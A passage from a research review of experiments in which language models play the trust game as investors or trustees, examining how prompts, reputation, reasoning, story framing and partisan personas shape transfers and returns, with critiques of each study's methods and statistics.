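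### Selfish and unselfish players

Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish affected the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as the choice of model did. To find comparable people, the researchers used a separate task in which each woman divided 50 units between herself and a stranger. They classified those who gave less than 5 as selfish and those who gave at least 15 as unselfish. Each group made up about 30% of the women.

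The table shows the one-round results. Some of the models' figures are calculated from their published differences from people.

| Player | Selfish: sent | Selfish: returned | Unselfish: sent | Unselfish: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 18% | 66% | 20% |
| Bard | about 49% | 17% | 66% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 7% | 73% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 0% | 87% | 38% |

Women classed as unselfish by their gifts returned only 2 percentage points more than women classed as selfish. Changing the word in the prompt from "selfish" to "unselfish" raised ChatGPT-4's return by 43 points and Claude's by 38. This difference arises partly because the models were asked to play a selfish character, while the women were classed as selfish for giving a stranger little, such as 4 of 50 units. Even so, a researcher who wants a model to represent the less generous third of a population should not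 expect the word "selfish" to produce that behaviour.

According to the abstract, all the models showed less trust and reciprocity than humans when told to be selfish. But in the one-round game, Bard sent and returned almost exactly what the selfish women did. In the first round of the six-round game, it returned 9%, while the women returned 28%.

Selfish Claude is the only player here that matches the theory as a trustee, returning nothing in either the one-round or the six-round game. As an investor, it still sent 20% of its points in the one-round game, 66% in the first of six rounds, and 18% with the die. Claude was also playing the trustee, and a selfish investor should send nothing in any of these games to a trustee who never repays.

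ChatGPT-4 sent 73% when instructed to be unselfish, close to the roughly 70% that GPT-4 sent when it played the 53 invented characters. This fits the suspicion that the characters' flattering biographies had much the same effect as an instruction to be unselfish.

### Thirty games in one reply

Ou and colleagues asked for 30 one-round games, or five of the longer games, at a time in the same conversation, and the model wrote out both players' decisions. This is a serious limitation because it is unclear whether any player was responding to another.

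By the twentieth game, the model's context contains nineteen earlier transfers and returns. The model may repeat them, or it may vary the numbers because a list of thirty identical games would look odd. The spread of the answers may then reflect what a plausible set of results looks like, rather than how much the model's decisions would vary if it faced the same choice in thirty separate runs.

The games also provide less evidence than their number suggests. At 30 per reply, 660 one-round games come from only 22 replies. If ρ is the correlation between games in the same reply, n games in batches of m carry about as much information as

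n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent games. With 660 games, batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about 97. Many of the small slopes in the study are statistically significant, but tests that treat every game as independent would overstate the evidence for them.

Self-play in a single reply could also explain why the slopes are so small. A human trustee decides how to respond to a stranger who has risked 12 points, but a model writing both parts has no stranger to respond to. It may be describing a typical game, and if everyone in that game sends and returns about half, there is no slope. The model might also have exaggerated how much the selfish and unselfish personas differed from the default if it could still see its default answers, which the researchers requested first.

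The averages still show what these chatbots produced when asked to simulate the game. But to learn how a model responds to a given transfer, researchers have to separate the investor from the trustee.

### Players with separate profiles

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, had language models play both roles in a simulation system called Light Society. They used answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and circumstances, to write a profile of each respondent with details such as country, age and social class. One simulated person received 10 dollars and chose how much to send. Another received three times the amount sent and chose how much to return.

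Gemini 2.0 Flash played the trustees. The average amount returned rose roughly linearly with the amount sent, while the share returned fluctuated across transfer sizes. Investors made a profit at most transfer sizes, so at those sizes the trustees returned, on average, more than a third of what they received. In the study by Ashraf and colleagues, human trustees, who also could return only what they received, left investors with a loss at every transfer size except the largest.

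Guan and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the simulated people follow norms of reciprocity. A straight line is weak evidence of this, because nearly every motive produces one. If the investor sends s of 10 dollars and the trustee starts with nothing, three common rules are

- exact repayment, r = s
- half of the amount received, r = 1.5s
- equal final payoffs, r = 2s − 5, or nothing when s is below 2.5.

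All three are straight lines, apart from the flat start of the last one. They differ in where the line begins. If the amount returned is r = a + bs, the share of the amount received is

r/3s = b/3 + a/3s.

When a is zero, the share returned is the same for every transfer. When a is negative, as in the rule for equal payoffs, the share rises with the transfer, and when a is positive, it falls. Returns can therefore rise linearly whether or not the trustee seems to reward trust, and a small difference in the value of a can decide which.

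The fluctuating shares are consistent with a roughly constant share plus noise. Rounding could cause some of the noise. After a transfer of 1 dollar, a trustee that returns whole dollars can return only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. After a transfer of 10 dollars, one dollar more or less changes the share by about 3 percentage points.

The amount returned also varied with the trustee's education and place of residence when the transfer was the same. Investors with more education or a higher social class sent more. Two models produced this pattern among investors, although they differed in how much investors sent overall. Both models could have learned the same stereotypes from similar text, so their agreement is not independent evidence about people.

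Guan and colleagues also report that the difference between young and old investors became more pronounced as they simulated more players. A larger simulation makes a difference easier to detect because random variation averages out, but it doesn't make the underlying difference larger. It also can't show whether real young and old people differ in the same way.

### Repayment when other players hear about it

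In the studies above, at most the current partner learns how a trustee behaved. Outside the laboratory, people who break a promise often have to deal with others who have heard about it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether this kind of reputation affects language models. Their framework, ALIGN, gives each player its own memory and lets players post public messages about how others behaved, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

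The prompts instruct every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The results therefore show how well the models pursue a selfish goal under different conditions, not how generous they would be without that instruction.

In an investment game with separate investors and trustees, the researchers recorded both the share invested and the share returned. They report that gossip raised players' earnings, as it did in their other games. Returns don't change an investor and trustee's combined earnings, so higher average earnings mean that investors sent more. They might have done so because trustees repaid more, but confirming that requires checking the share returned.

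The clearest results come from a simpler donation game. In each round, one player can give up 1 point so that another receives 5, and players then swap roles and meet new partners. The donor's choice resembles the trustee's because the donor gives up points that the recipient will never be able to repay. Unlike a trustee's return, a donation increases the players' combined total.

The theory is easy to apply. A selfish player donates only if this brings something back later. With a known last round, the usual backward reasoning rules out every donation. With no fixed end and no gossip, nobody else learns of the donation, so it cannot pay. With gossip and no fixed end, paying 1 point now can protect a gift of 5 points in the next round. If a player values the next round's points at a fraction γ of today's, donating is worthwhile when

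5γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which easily meets this condition, so donating is one possible equilibrium, although universal refusal remains another. The table shows how often each model donated.

| Model | No fixed end, no gossip | Known end, gossip | No fixed end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 60% |
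| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 69% |

Six of the eight models gave nothing when gossip was impossible, and all of them gave most of the time when gossip was possible and the game had no fixed end. Ou and colleagues found a much weaker response to the game's structure in the chatbots of 2023. The models here are newer, but their prompts also specified what to maximise and had them consider whether another action would earn more, so the stronger response may not be due to the newer models alone.

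Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning. They class the last four models in the table as reasoning models and find that these cooperate when it benefits them, while some ordinary chat models cooperate even when it doesn't. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick do fit this description of chat models. However, the clearest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers ran with reasoning on and off. It gave nothing in the first two conditions either way, and its donations in the third rose only from 94% to 100%. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from which models are in them.

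This implies that a model's repayment in the trust game may depend greatly on who will learn of it. Zhu and colleagues fixed the players' temperature at 0 and ran each condition only five times, so the exact percentages are less certain than the broad contrast between the columns.

### Trustees with only two choices

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how training changes cooperation and includes a trust game. (A different team, whose first author is also named Liu, built *HumanStudy-Bench*.) It compares three training stages in seven families of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage is a base model trained only to continue text, the second adds training on example answers, and the third adds training on preferences or rewards.

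This version of the trust game has one investor and two trustees. The investor either keeps 10 points or invests all of them. An investment gives each trustee 10, 15 or 20 points, depending on the multiplier. Each trustee then either keeps everything or returns a preset amount between 6 and 9 points.

The investor needs both trustees to repay, because one return of at most 9 points doesn't cover the investment. If the fixed return is 5(1 + k) and each trustee repays with probability p, the investor expects 10p(1 + k). Investing pays on average when

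p ≥ 1/(1 + k).

The trustees must repay at least 83% of the time when the return is 6 points (k = 0.2), and at least 56% of the time when it is 9 points (k = 0.8).

All three players choose at the same time, so the trustees state what they would do if the investor invests. This resembles the strategy method with a single possible transfer. A trustee who promises to repay therefore pays nothing if the investor keeps the money.

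Liu, Du and colleagues report how often players cooperated, but they combine the investor and the two trustees in one figure, which in their main results weights each player equally. A rate of 67% could then mean that every trustee promised to repay and no investor invested, or that every investor invested and half of the trustees promised to repay. So we can't tell from the published differences between training stages whether training made trustees less trustworthy. The differences show only that, with up to forty past rounds visible, both later stages cooperated less on average than the base models.

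In another test, which does provide evidence about trustees, the researchers gave the models the same invented histories and told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. The average cooperation rate, which gives equal weight to the investor and a typical trustee, was 73.9% in the last round and 75.4% when the game was likely to continue.

Write I for the share of investors who invest and T for the share of trustees who promise to repay. In the last round,

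(I + T)/2 = 73.9%, so T = 147.8% − I.

Since I cannot exceed 100%, T must be at least 47.8%. On average, at least about half of the trustees' answers were promises to repay, even though there was no later round and a selfish trustee would keep everything. The true share could be much higher. This average covers all three training stages, including base models, which are not chat models.

Telling the models that the game would probably continue raised cooperation by only 1.5 percentage points, and the effect varied so much between model families that it could easily be zero. The same instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points in a game about sharing a common resource, so the models did not always ignore this information. ALIGN's agents had explicit instructions to be selfish, and most were also larger models, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

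Liu, Du and colleagues also found that models cooperated less when they were shown more past rounds. Across six games, including the trust game, showing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after training on example answers and 11 after the final stage of training, but by only about 1 point in the base models. This may be because a refusal stays visible for longer and provokes others. People in the Utrecht experiment rewarded generous partners and punished selfish ones, so responding to the past is human-like, but these models may have difficulty resuming cooperation afterwards.

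### Measuring the whole curve

The game in *COOPSHIFT* cannot show how repayment changes with the amount entrusted, because the investor can send only one amount and the trustee can return only one. Ou and colleagues published slopes and averages from simulated games. Huang and colleagues tested models from July 2026 as trustees, but their measure, the distance from human choices, does not show how much a model returns at each transfer size. The simulation by Guan and colleagues comes closest to a full repayment curve, with one Gemini model's average returns at each transfer size. None of these studies reports a complete curve for a model released in 2026.

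With 50 separate conversations for each of ten possible transfers, measuring such a curve would take only 500 short answers per model and no second player. Reporting the returns in points or dollars would avoid the confusion over denominators. A researcher could also run the test twice, giving the trustee an endowment in only one version. A trustee that equalized final payoffs would have a different curve in each version. A model that returned the same share in both would be dividing the money it received without accounting for what each player already had.

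## Models investing with programmed trustees

A programmed trustee follows a fixed rule, so any change in the transfers comes from the investor or from random sampling, and researchers can calculate the most an investor could have earned. When the trustee's choices also change, it is hard to tell what the investor has learned. If transfers fall in round six, the investor may have become more cautious, or the trustee may have started to keep more. The chatbots in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* hardly adjusted their transfers to earlier returns, but each one wrote both players' parts.

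### Ten rounds with a trustee that never changes

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had six models play the investor for ten rounds. Both players received 10 dollars each round. The trustee was a program that always returned 0, 50 or 100% of the tripled transfer, although the prompt described it as another person. The prompt also stated how many rounds remained, that the partner would stay the same, and the average amounts the model had sent and received so far. Its first line described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

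Four of the six were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and a Llama model trained to imitate R1. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

Li and colleagues scored each model by dividing its final total by the best attainable total. The investor's payoff in each round is again 10 + s(3y − 1), where s is the amount sent and y the share returned. For each dollar sent, the investor therefore loses 1 dollar with the 0% trustee, gains 50 cents with the 50% trustee and gains 2 dollars with the 100% trustee. Over ten rounds, the best total with the 0% trustee is 100 dollars, reached by sending nothing. The best totals with the 50% and 100% trustees are 150 and 300 dollars, both reached by sending everything.

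An investor who never sends anything always ends with 100 dollars and scores

100/100 = 1.00, 100/150 = 0.67 and 100/300 = 0.33.

When told to maximise profit, o1-mini got exactly those scores. The lowest possible score with the 50% trustee is 0.67. With the same instruction, o3-mini scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.40, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.75.

The scores are easier to compare as average transfers. Solving the payoff formula for s gives the figures below, in dollars per round. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the figures may be off by up to $0.15.

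| Model | Profit-maximising: 0% trustee | 50% | 100% | Helpful: 0% trustee | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| R1-trained Llama | 0.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

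When prompted to act as a helpful assistant, o3-mini sent more than any other model to the two trustees that returned money, and it almost stopped sending to the one that kept everything. Over one game with each trustee, it would earn about 527 dollars in total with this prompt, but 320 when told to maximise profit. The instruction to maximise profit also lowered the total for every other model except GPT-3.5, whose total barely changed.

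The risk-seeking instruction had the opposite effect on o3-mini, which sent all 10 dollars to every trustee in every round and so ended with nothing when the trustee returned nothing. In a later round, it wrote that the trustee might still change its behaviour. In the same situation, o1-mini sent 8.7 dollars on average, DeepSeek-R1 4.3 and the R1-trained Llama 2.4. Under both of these instructions, the adjective in the prompt largely determined how much o3-mini sent, and the trustee's record had little or no effect.

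### Does sending nothing show a failure to look ahead?

Li and colleagues conclude that o1-mini and o3-mini pursued short-term profit and could not reason about the later rewards of trust, whereas DeepSeek's models planned ahead. But an investor that plans ahead by backward induction from round ten would also send nothing if the trustee is selfish, so the transfers alone can't show whether a model was short-sighted or had reasoned this way.

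The models' written reasons give some support to the view that they were short-sighted. One excerpt describes the ten-round interaction as a "one-shot game" and never mentions a last round. (The paper attributes it to o1-mini in the main text and to o3-mini in the appendix.) But in another excerpt, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly worked backwards from round ten. Li and colleagues also found that o1-mini behaved much the same when they left out the number of remaining rounds, whereas a model that relied on backward induction might have changed its transfers.

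The models may still have been able to look ahead. Under the helpful instruction, both responded to what the trustee had done. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the prompts told o4-mini, a later model in the same series, to be far-sighted, and it took later rewards into account. The ability to look ahead therefore seems to depend on the instructions.

More likely, "profit-maximizing" led the models to the textbook solution, which assumes that the trustee is selfish. The prompt doesn't include this assumption, but in one excerpt o1-mini wrote that the receiver wants to maximise their own profit. The assumption predicts human behaviour poorly. In the six-round games in Utrecht, after full transfers, human trustees returned 57% of what they received.

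DeepSeek-R1's success also came partly from this kind of forecast. In two excerpts, it took the phrase "randomly matched" to mean that it would have a new partner each round. It sent all 10 dollars in one, because people in trust experiments often return more than a third, and nothing in the other, because it assumed a rational trustee. It made both decisions without planning how to build trust with a partner over ten rounds.

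### The price of finding out

An investor who never sends money can't learn whether the trustee would return any. In a later round, o1-mini wrote that transfers clearly brought no benefit, since it had sent 0 dollars and received 0. But all three trustees return nothing when they receive nothing, so this record doesn't distinguish them. Game theorists call such a belief self-confirming, because an investor who acts on it never tests it.

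Testing it would have been cheap. Suppose the investor sends 1 dollar in the first round, then sends everything if the trustee returns half and nothing if the trustee returns nothing. With the 50% trustee, the investor ends with 10.50 + 9 × 15 = 145.50 dollars, which is 45.50 more than by never sending. With the 0% trustee, the investor ends with 99 dollars, which is 1 less. If p is the probability that the trustee returns half rather than nothing, the test is worthwhile when

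45.5p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 2.2%.

A profit-maximising investor would therefore have to be almost certain that the trustee is selfish before refusing to invest at all. The calculation assumes that the first return predicts the later ones, which is true of the program but not of a strategic partner. An investor whose partner repaid half for nine rounds and kept everything in the tenth would still end with 130.50 dollars.

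People seem to invest in roughly this way. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) describes Cochard and colleagues' finding that transfers and returns rise over repeated rounds, although transfers often drop suddenly near the end when players know which round is last.

### A fresh conversation each round

Li and colleagues started a new conversation in every round, so the model had access only to averages, not to its earlier decisions. If a trustee returns a fixed percentage, the averages are enough to work out that percentage. If the investor has sent 2 dollars on average and received 6, the trustee must be returning everything. DeepSeek-R1 made this inference in one excerpt and sent 10 dollars.

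Because each round started a new conversation, an investor that decided in round one to start small and then send more had to work out this plan again in round two. Part of the models' apparent inability to build trust may therefore come from the experiment's design, though all six models played under the same conditions.

As a check, Li and colleagues removed the averages from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, and its transfers did not change substantially. This is hard to explain, because the model was supposed to learn how the trustee behaved from those averages. Perhaps the comparison used the 50% trustee, to which GPT-4o-mini sent about half of its money. It might well send that much without any information.

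### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

An investor can earn too little because its expectations are wrong or because it doesn't act on them. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, none of which is a reasoning model, act on their expectations. The researchers first asked each model how traits such as age or openness to experience affect trust. In one published answer, a model predicted that extremely liberal people would send an average of 6.50 of their 10 dollars and extremely conservative people 3.50. Each model then played the investor as 50 characters with different traits, making one decision per character.

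The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with the order of their actual average transfers. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median correlation over nine traits.

| Question put to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are more trusting? | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
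| The same, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars would each group send? | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game to the models did not make their beliefs better predictors of their play. Mannekote and colleagues report that asking for dollar amounts gave more accurate rankings, but these medians hardly support that, and the small Llama's median fell to zero.

Some of the perfect matches are also weak evidence. Citizenship has only two groups, so a random guess gets the order right half the time. With three groups, a random guess is right one time in six. The match for openness is more convincing, because all three models predicted and produced the same order however the researchers asked. But when the models predicted dollar amounts, they overestimated the share of the variation in transfers due to openness by about 55 percentage points.

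Adding a model's own beliefs to the prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. The researchers also gave the models slightly altered beliefs to check whether their play followed them, and the correlations were only 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. Telling a model that older people are more trusting, for example, is therefore not a reliable way to simulate a population in which they are.

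### Forecasting six rounds with a known trustee

In a second experiment, Mannekote and colleagues programmed trustees to return at most 1, 3 or 5 dollars in each round. Each model forecast its transfers for six rounds and then played those rounds. The forecasts were generally less accurate for later rounds, except that the smaller Llama's errors stayed flat or fell slightly with the 3- and 5-dollar trustees.

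Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. The forecasting prompt described the trustee's rule, while the published template for playing gave the history of past rounds and had no separate place for the rule. The model playing the game may therefore have had to learn a rule that the forecasting model was told.

These trustees require a different lesson from those of Li and colleagues. If the trustee returns at most c dollars, an investor who sends s ends the round with

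10 − s + (3s or c, whichever is smaller).

In whole dollars, the best transfer is 1 to the 3-dollar trustee, which leaves the investor with 12, and 2 to the 5-dollar trustee, which leaves 13. No whole-dollar transfer to the 1-dollar trustee makes a profit. Sending all 10 dollars is the best choice with a trustee that returns half, but it would leave the investor with only 5 even with the 5-dollar trustee. An investor has to learn how repayment changes with the transfer, which an average return doesn't show.

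The forecasts published for one character, a 25-year-old from Arkansas, miss these opportunities. With the 3-dollar trustee, he would send 3 dollars in each of the first four rounds and break even. With the 5-dollar trustee, he would send 3 dollars in rounds two and three and nothing in the others, although each transfer of 3 dollars would earn him 2. In one explanation, the trustee receives 3 dollars and returns 5, which the rules don't allow. The model was prompted to consider the character's personality as well as game theory, so it need not have maximised his earnings. But several explanations give this as the aim, so the problem here looks more like bad arithmetic than distrust.

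Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might act more consistently on their beliefs, but they did not test any.

### Reading a trustee's record

Investors can also learn from how a trustee treated other people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on invented documents about people who use AI. Some copies got documents in which these users mostly want to help others, and some got documents in which they mostly want to exploit others. Each copy then had 10 dollars to invest and was shown a record of the trustee's past exchanges. In some trials, the trustee was a random device instead of a person, but its record showed the same amounts.

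| Record | Average sent after documents about helpful users | Average sent after documents about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 10 generous exchanges | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Person, 3 exploitative exchanges | 0 | 0 |
| Person, 10 exploitative exchanges | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Device, 10 generous exchanges | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Device, 10 exploitative exchanges | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Both kinds of copy sent more money to trustees with a generous record. But the copies trained on helpful users sent nothing after three bad exchanges and 4.3 dollars after ten, so they trusted the trustee more when they had more evidence against it. The other copies sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record and 7.2 dollars to a device with the same record, whereas an investor who cared only about money would treat the two alike.

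Stated expectations again predicted transfers poorly. After ten generous exchanges with a trustee described as a user of AI assistants, both kinds of copy expected about 15 dollars back if they sent all 10, a gain of about 5 dollars. Yet one kind sent 8.6 dollars on average and the other only 3.7. Kumar and colleagues deliberately altered these models, so the amounts don't represent any released product.

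### Reasoning models in 2026

No study in this report repeats Li and colleagues' test with models from 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 25 models in 38 games, many of them against programmed opponents. The basic prompts gave the rules, the history and a question, and added no goal such as maximising profit.

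Affonso combines results from a one-round trust game, a ten-round trust game and a game about wages and effort into a trust index from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.66, and GPT-5 Nano lowest, at 0.03. GPT-5 Nano therefore showed almost no trust even without the instruction that preceded o1-mini's fall to zero. It was not typical of OpenAI's models. The eight that Affonso tested averaged 0.40, or about 0.45 without GPT-5 Nano.

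It is also unclear how much reasoning contributed to this result. Affonso doesn't list GPT-5 Nano among the "thinking" models, although it can reason before it answers. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off gives a clearer test. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was only slightly lower with reasoning on for both Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3%, against 39.8% with it off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5%, against 28.5%).

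A model's cooperation rate in these games only roughly indicates how it invests. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 20% of the time but had a trust index of 0.59. The index doesn't show how quickly a model learned which trustees return money. The strongest models also played each game only once against each programmed opponent.

The round-by-round results from the cooperation games show that newer models can respond both to a partner's past choices and to a known last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% after its opponent had not. Its cooperation did not fall between the ninth round and the tenth, which was the last. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, so it followed the classical prediction in the last round but not in all the earlier ones. In the game designed by Li and colleagues, an investor who did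 the same, sending everything for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, would earn 145 of the possible 150 dollars with the 50% trustee.

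## Experiments that change the wording, the partner or the stakes

o3-mini sent either nothing or everything to a trustee that always returned half, depending on one adjective in the prompt. In several experiments, researchers have tried to separate the prompt's effect from the model's by changing the description of the game, the partner or the amount of money at stake.

### Forty stories with the same rules

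*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tests whether a model's choices under some descriptions of a game predict its choices under another. In the trust game, the models played only the investor. The plain version opens with "Standard trust-game experiment" and describes the partner as an anonymous participant. Dong and colleagues also used 40 stories, most of which ChatGPT wrote. In one, the money goes to a business partner for a joint marketing campaign, and in another it helps to open a new branch. The rules were the same in every version. The investor held between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, the multiplier was between two and four, and the partner could return any amount.

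The models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the transfer from the endowment and the multiplier, once to data from several stories and once to data from another story. They then compared the two formulas' predictions for new games in that other story. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of predictions relate to the model's actual choices in the same way and 1 if they have nothing in common.

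The average was 0.525 in the trust game and 0.052 in a choice between two lotteries. Dong and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to wording in games that bring fairness, cooperation or reciprocity to mind.

A score of 0.525 can result from small changes in the predictions and doesn't mean that half the money moved. The researchers sorted the predictions into 20 bins, and if every transfer in the test data is a different amount, the score is the share of predictions that land in a different bin. If the predictions are spread evenly from 500 to 5,000 dollars, each bin is 225 dollars wide. A story that raises every prediction by 112 dollars then moves about half of them into the next bin, which gives a score of about 0.5.

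In the lottery task, the model can only answer A or B. The same small shift would move some predictions out of each bin and similar ones into it, and these changes would mostly cancel out, leaving the score close to zero. Part of the difference between the two games may therefore come from the number of possible answers. The four games with hundreds or thousands of possible amounts all scored between 0.46 and 0.53, and the other three scored about 0.2 or less.

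Dong and colleagues also report a more familiar measure. In the trust game, the typical prediction error was about 3% larger when the formula came from other stories, compared with 0.3% in the lottery task. If the formula fitted to the story itself is right on average, the extra error implies that changing the story moved the predicted transfer by roughly

√(1.03² − 1) ≈ 0.25

of the usual prediction error. So wording mattered more in the trust game than in the lottery, but on average it mattered less than the ordinary variation between a model's answers. A few stories could still have had large effects. The researchers don't report the average transfer for each story, which would show this directly.

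Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the trust-game score, where lower is better, by 0.044 on average. The larger Llama improved from about 0.69 to 0.55, but the smaller one worsened from about 0.32 to 0.44. Dong and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was fairly stable in three other games, but did not test it in the trust game.

They treat any response to the story as a failure, because the story doesn't affect the payoffs. This is clearly right for the lotteries, where the prompt states the odds. But in the trust game, the investor has to guess how much will come back, and a sensible person might expect a different return from a marketing campaign than from a new branch. So some of the models' sensitivity to the story could be reasonable inference about the partner.

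### Political allies and opponents

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), Moon, Kang and colleagues varied the partner's political party. They used base models and gave each simulated investor a long life story. They matched these investors to the participants in two American experiments, from 2015 and 2019, in which Democrats and Republicans sent money to members of either party. The table compares the average amounts sent by people and by Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters.

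| Investor and trustee | People, 2015 | Model, 2015 | People, 2019 | Model, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat to Democrat | 4.29 | 4.20 | 4.99 | 5.02 |
| Democrat to Republican | 3.64 | 3.70 | 2.88 | 3.53 |
| Republican to Republican | 4.40 | 4.49 | 4.65 | 4.97 |
| Republican to Democrat | 3.18 | 3.13 | 2.89 | 2.97 |

This close match depends on two additions to the prompt. One states the year, and the other is a consistency procedure that reminds the model of the character's identity and party and removes implausible answers. With neither addition, the model's investors in the 2015 version sent allies only 0.04 units more than opponents. Either addition alone raised the gap to about a third of a unit, and both together raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.93 for humans. Because the consistency procedure repeats the party labels, it may create some of the favouritism that the researchers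 want to measure.

The format of the character description also affects the results. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, played Democrats in the 2015 experiment with four kinds of description. They favoured their own party by 1.07 when the description was a list of questions and answers, 0.56 when it addressed the model as "you", and 0.65, the same as the human figure, when it was a life story. When it was a short biography in the first person, the figure was only 0.02, so a researcher who had tried only that format would have found almost no party bias.

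Moon and colleagues used Mistral-Small to investigate why people's favouritism had doubled between the two experiments, from 0.93 to 1.94. The researchers who ran the later experiment suspected that Americans had become more partisan. But the instructions and the pool of participants had also changed, so Moon and colleagues simulated all eight combinations of year, instructions and pool. Switching to the later instructions, which put more emphasis on the bad outcomes of trusting, raised simulated favouritism by 0.41 on average. Switching the pool raised it by 0.27 and switching the year by 0.16.

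Nobody has run the six missing combinations with people, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, people also respond strongly to the wording of a trust game, and a model that ignored the wording would imitate them badly. But Dong and colleagues want to choose a model to make decisions on someone's behalf. An employer who delegates decisions to a model wants the same decision regardless of how a colleague phrases the request.

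### Small talk and larger budgets

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested whether earlier contact between two models affects investment. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and paired each model with a copy of itself. Some investors first exchanged three rounds of small talk with the trustee. Others saw an invented earlier conversation, such as one between podcast partners or gaming friends. Still others received an instruction that called the trustee a trusted confidant.

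The investor then answered 36 prompts, made up of 12 questions each asked with budgets of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 dollars. Only two of the 12 questions closely resemble the trust game. They ask how much the investor would like to give to a partner who can return up to two or five times as much. Three others offer a loan at 10% interest, one asks for a gift, and the rest are mostly games about cooperating or splitting money. Buyl and colleagues average all the answers into one trust score, so a model that gives money away with no prospect of a return also counts as trusting.

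The table shows the average share of the budget that each model committed without any earlier contact, counting a choice to cooperate as 100%.

| Model | $10 budget | $1,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 75% |

Most answers were zero, the whole budget, or a simple fraction of it such as a half or a fifth, so an average of 79% doesn't describe a typical answer. Each percentage is also based on only 12 answers, one per question at temperature 0. One answer changing from the whole budget to zero would produce GPT-4o's fall of about 8 points, and three such changes would produce Gemini's fall of 25 points. Gemini seems to become more cautious as the budget grows, but there is little evidence that the other two models do.

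Earlier contact mostly raised Gemini's investments. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which was already investing most of its money and had less room for an increase. DeepSeek invested significantly less after contact when the budget was large, and Buyl and colleagues infer that rapport had begun to cause distrust. This may be sensible, since friendly conversation from a stranger followed by a request for 100,000 dollars resembles fraud.

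Telling the investor only that it was talking to another language model had less effect than describing a particular relationship.

### People who invest with a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, put people in the investor's role and GPT-4o in the trustee's. They recruited 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on an everyday topic such as food, then received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the model. The experimenters tripled the amount sent.

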